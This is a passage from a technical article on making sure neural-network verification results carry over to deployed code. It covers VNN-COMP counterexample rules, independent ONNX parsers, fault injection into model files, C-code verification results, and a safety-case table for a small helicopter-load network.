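The verification competition routinely runs reported counterexamples in ONNX Runtime, but its rules have changed as the organisers learned how much rounding matters. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) gives two sets of results, one with no tolerance and one that allows an error of 10⁻⁶, because the organisers had found that the same counterexample could give different outputs on different hardware.

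A tolerance can make contradictory answers both count as correct. Suppose the property is y > 0.25 and the network's lowest output in the region is 0.2500005. The property holds, but with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ the input that produces this output would still be accepted as a counterexample.

In 2026 the organisers therefore required the input to lie exactly within the region. They ran it on a CPU with fixed versions of ONNX Runtime, ONNX and Python, and treated the output as follows:

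| Output in ONNX Runtime | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Violates the property exactly | Full points, and any competing proof counts as wrong |
| Violates it only with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ | Full points, but competing proofs stand |
| Doesn't violate it even then | Incorrect |

This is a sensible compromise for a competition. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on how the chosen runtime does its arithmetic.

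A manufacturer should also replay counterexamples in the deployed build. Manino and colleagues did something close to this when they converted competition networks to C. Competition tools had found violations of 208 properties, and the researchers ran the counterexamples through the C code. For two properties, none of the counterexamples (five for one, six for the other) still violated the property. For each of the other 206, at least one did, which is good evidence that neither the competition tools nor the code generator had badly misread those networks.

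A proof comes with no counterexample to replay, but an engineer can get one by asking the verifier to prove a property known to be false. In the toy network, y reaches its maximum of 3 at (1, 1), so asking the verifier to prove y < 2.9 should produce a counterexample near that corner. The engineer can then check its output in both ONNX Runtime and the product. If the loader had dropped the "+ 1", the verifier would wrongly prove y < 2.9, and running the original file at (1, 1) would expose the error. This tests the verifier's copy of the network at the extremes of its output, which random inputs seldom reach, but it can miss faults that affect other parts of the region.

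### Using a second parser

A different program can load the same ONNX file and repeat the calculation. Two MathWorks examples show how a team might do this for the ACAS Xu networks. In *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, the user verifies the VNN-COMP properties in MATLAB. *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* then runs α,β-CROWN on the original ONNX files.

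Comparing the numerical bounds that two programs compute at chosen inputs is a much more sensitive test than comparing their verdicts, which can match even if one program loaded the wrong network. The programs' parsers also need to be independent, which rules out pairs of programs that share auto_LiRPA, such as α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT.

Writing another parser may now take fairly little work. Ladner and colleagues report that the developers of Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, built the whole verifier in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. A loader for the few operators in one small network should take far less time. The main risk is that a new parser repeats an old mistake, such as applying the rules of Softmax 13 to an opset 11 file. An AI tool that learned from existing ONNX code might do this, and so might a person who read only the latest documentation.

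Researchers routinely compare verifiers, but usually to find wrong verdicts. Using a number-by-number comparison of the verifiers' parsers in a safety case is a proposal, not an established practice.

### Injecting known faults

All these checks might pass because the translation is correct or because the checks are too weak. To tell the difference, an engineer can introduce faults on purpose. The engineer keeps the original file for ONNX Runtime, gives the verifier an altered copy, and finds out whether the checks notice. Faults that earlier sections described make a good starting set:

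- remove a bias, or skip a ReLU;
- change a pooling layer's padding or step size;
- replace batch normalisation's ε with the default;
- relabel an opset 13 file as opset 11;
- swap two outputs of the same shape.

If the checks catch 45 of 50 altered files, the engineer can use the five they miss to choose which inputs to add. Some alterations don't change the function, such as swapping SAME_UPPER and SAME_LOWER where the padding is even, so the engineer has to exclude them from the count. The set should also include unaltered files, to reveal false alarms.

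The closest published work is Zhou and colleagues' benchmark of hidden counterexamples, which also includes ordinary problems so that developers can't assume every proof is wrong. But they put the flaw in the network, and every tool receives the same file. Their method tests whether the verifier as a whole gives false proofs, while altered files test whether a team's checks would notice a bad translation. Nobody seems to have published a fault-injection study of ONNX import, though one could take little effort to run.

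A high score doesn't guarantee that the checks would catch a new kind of fault, since people can inject only the faults they have thought of.

### Fewer translations to check

The most reliable way to avoid a translation error is to generate the product's code from exactly the file that the verifier reads. That file should include any manual adjustments, such as those Valot and colleagues made for their code generators. A mistake in an adjustment then affects both the verified network and the product, so the proof remains valid for the product. The team still has to measure accuracy again on the adjusted file, because the mistake could reduce it.

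Restricting the model to a small set of operators, as SONNX's profile would, also helps. A network that uses only Gemm and Relu has no padding, pooling or normalisation to misread, and an engineer could write an independent loader for it in an afternoon. However, designers may have to give up a more accurate or efficient architecture.

Valot and colleagues add that each translation needs a qualified tool, a tool with enough service history, or a review of the model before and after it. For a graph with ten nodes, a careful review may be the least work of the three.

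### Verifying the generated C code

A team could also skip f_V and prove the property of the C program. Manino and colleagues made the main detailed attempt at this. They turned networks into plain C with two code generators, onnx2c and keras2c. For each property, they then wrote a short main program that gives the inputs arbitrary values in the allowed range, runs the network and calls an error function if the output is unacceptable. A software verifier tries to prove that no execution can reach that call.

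Their largest networks had 170,000 parameters. Each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per program, and the results became much worse as the programs grew:

| Type of code | Programs | Correct verdicts, average of eight tools |
|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 86 | 42% |
| Activation functions | 57 | 25% |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 16% |
| Networks built for the benchmark | 380 | 6–10%, depending on type |
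| Control networks from VNN-COMP | 296 | 3% |
| Trajectory networks from VNN-COMP | 35 | 0% |

The averages don't show how much the tools differed. CBMC gave the most correct verdicts (371), but 305 of those were violations, and it also reported 121 violations that didn't exist. ESBMC made no mistakes and proved 76 of the 450 true properties. PeSCo was the only tool that gave false proofs, with ten false and 24 correct. An assessor who wants a proof about C code probably has most reason to trust ESBMC, but it works only at a very small scale. On one family of networks with two hidden layers, all its proofs were for layers four units wide.

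Newer versions of a software verifier aren't always better. ESBMC's 2024 version gave 162 correct verdicts, the 2025 version gave 231 but also ten wrong ones, and the 2026 version gave 114 with none wrong. (All the authors of the study also work on ESBMC, though they ran it with its competition settings like the other tools.)

It is more practical to use C verifiers for narrower claims. Sá and colleagues did this for LeNet-5. Their proof covers memory safety and tensor shapes, and its steps averaged less than a second each. Generated C from SONNX could supply some of the operator code that the proof leaves out, but the C compiler and processor would remain unverified. TorchLean has a similar limit because George and colleagues treat its fast low-level routines as external interfaces, not verified code.

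*No Soundness in the Real World* proposes an intermediate approach in which a neural network verifier calculates bounds using the same arithmetic as the deployed program, but the paper doesn't implement such a verifier.

### Evidence for one small network

Valot and colleagues' helicopter-loads network is a good example because it has only three fully connected layers with ReLU, and they traced it from Keras to an aircraft processor. They didn't attempt a formal proof.

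Suppose the team now wants to prove that one predicted load stays at least 0.001 below a limit throughout a region of flight conditions. The table combines Valot and colleagues' measurements with further evidence an assessor could request. "Established" means people already produce that kind of evidence routinely, at least in research or general software work.

| Step | Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt | Status |
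|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The model is accurate enough | Mean absolute error of 0.033 on 2,000 samples, against a limit of 0.06 | Flight conditions unlike the samples | Established |
| Keras to ONNX | The file computes the trained function | Largest difference of 0.0000003 in a modified ONNX Runtime; further tests in the property's region | Faults that no test input triggers | Established |
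| File identity | The verifier and code generator read the same file | Signed manifest | None about identity if the keys are safe, but no evidence about the function | Established for models, proposal for translation settings |
| ONNX to verifier | The verifier loaded the right function | Single-input queries, a second parser and injected faults | Faults that nobody thought to inject | Proposal |
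| Property file | The limits and units match the aircraft's | Review, and test cases in physical units | A mistake shared by the reviewer and the writer | Established |
| Proof | The load stays 0.001 below the limit | UNSAT from two verifiers that share no library, with the margin in the query | Reasoning errors in both, and rounding | Established for verdicts, proposal for margins |
| ONNX to target | The C program stays within 0.001 of the verified function | Largest difference from Keras of 0.0000007 on 2,000 samples, on the processor itself | Larger differences elsewhere in the region | Established for sampling, proposal for a proved bound |
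| Installation | The aircraft runs the tested program | Hash of the installed binary and its settings | Changes to sensors or preprocessing | Established |

Valot and colleagues provide the measurements for training, export and the target. The proof would probably be one of the easier items to produce, since current verifiers handle much larger networks of this type.

The evidence about the target is the weakest part of the argument for a property that covers a whole region. The measured difference is about 1,400 times smaller than the margin, so a fault would have to be very large to matter, but 2,000 samples can't rule out such a fault in a small part of the region. The team could probably get stronger evidence for this network by using Murray's method to bound the rounding error throughout the region. They would need to adapt the method from class labels to a predicted load and confirm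 that the compiled code rounds as the method assumes.
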